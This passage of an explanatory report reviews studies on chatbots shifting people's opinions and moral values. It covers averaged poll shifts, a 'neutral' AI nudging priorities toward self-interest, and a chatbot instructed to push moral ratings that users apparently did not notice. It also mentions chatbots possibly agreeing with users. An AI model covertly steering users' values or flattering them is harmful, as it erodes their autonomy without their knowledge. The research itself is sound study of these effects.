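An average can't show whether people's views moved closer together or further apart. Suppose two people rate a proposal 4 and 6 out of 10. The average rises by one point if the second person moves to 8, which doubles the gap between them, or if the first moves to 6, which closes it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may agree with users more than political opponents would, but didn't test this explanation. They also warn against using the polls as a training target, because an AI could produce similar shifts in opinion by quite different means.

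### When an AI helps people reflect

An AI can influence reflection even when it is told to stay neutral. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice on one of the dilemmas. The researchers had instructed the AI to help with reasoning without recommending a decision or advocating any values. The control group read fixed considerations drawn from the same three models.

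Afterwards, the people who had talked to an AI gave more priority to personal interests, relative to social ones, than the control group. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model, and came mainly from values such as achievement and power. This shift wasn't necessarily for the worse, since people facing dilemmas may neglect their own interests. But participants' priorities depended on how they received help, and their opinions of the AI did not predict how far their priorities shifted. Asking Ines whether she trusts her companion would therefore be a poor way to find out how much it has influenced her.

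An AI that does try to persuade can have a longer effect. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if a person's rating was above the middle of the nine-point scale, and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, average ratings in the lenient condition fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and were 6.8 at the follow-up. Among the 26 of them who also had scenarios in the strict condition, those ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7.

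The design calls for some caution because the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people answer again. The control conversations might not reveal this drift, since high and low ratings could have moved in opposite directions and cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation, but a larger study that chose the direction of persuasion at random would be more convincing. People found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. Teng and colleagues infer that people didn't notice the persuasion, though someone could notice it and not mind.

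In the study by Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, the shift had almost disappeared by the next task. But that task was a different dilemma, and nobody went back to the earlier one, so the result doesn't show that a short delay is enough to undo the influence of a neutral AI. The advice people had written about the earlier dilemma still contained words and ideas from their conversations with the AI. If Ines decides to keep her companion at the end of a long talk with it, her usual priorities may return within the hour, but they would make a difference only if she reopened the decision.
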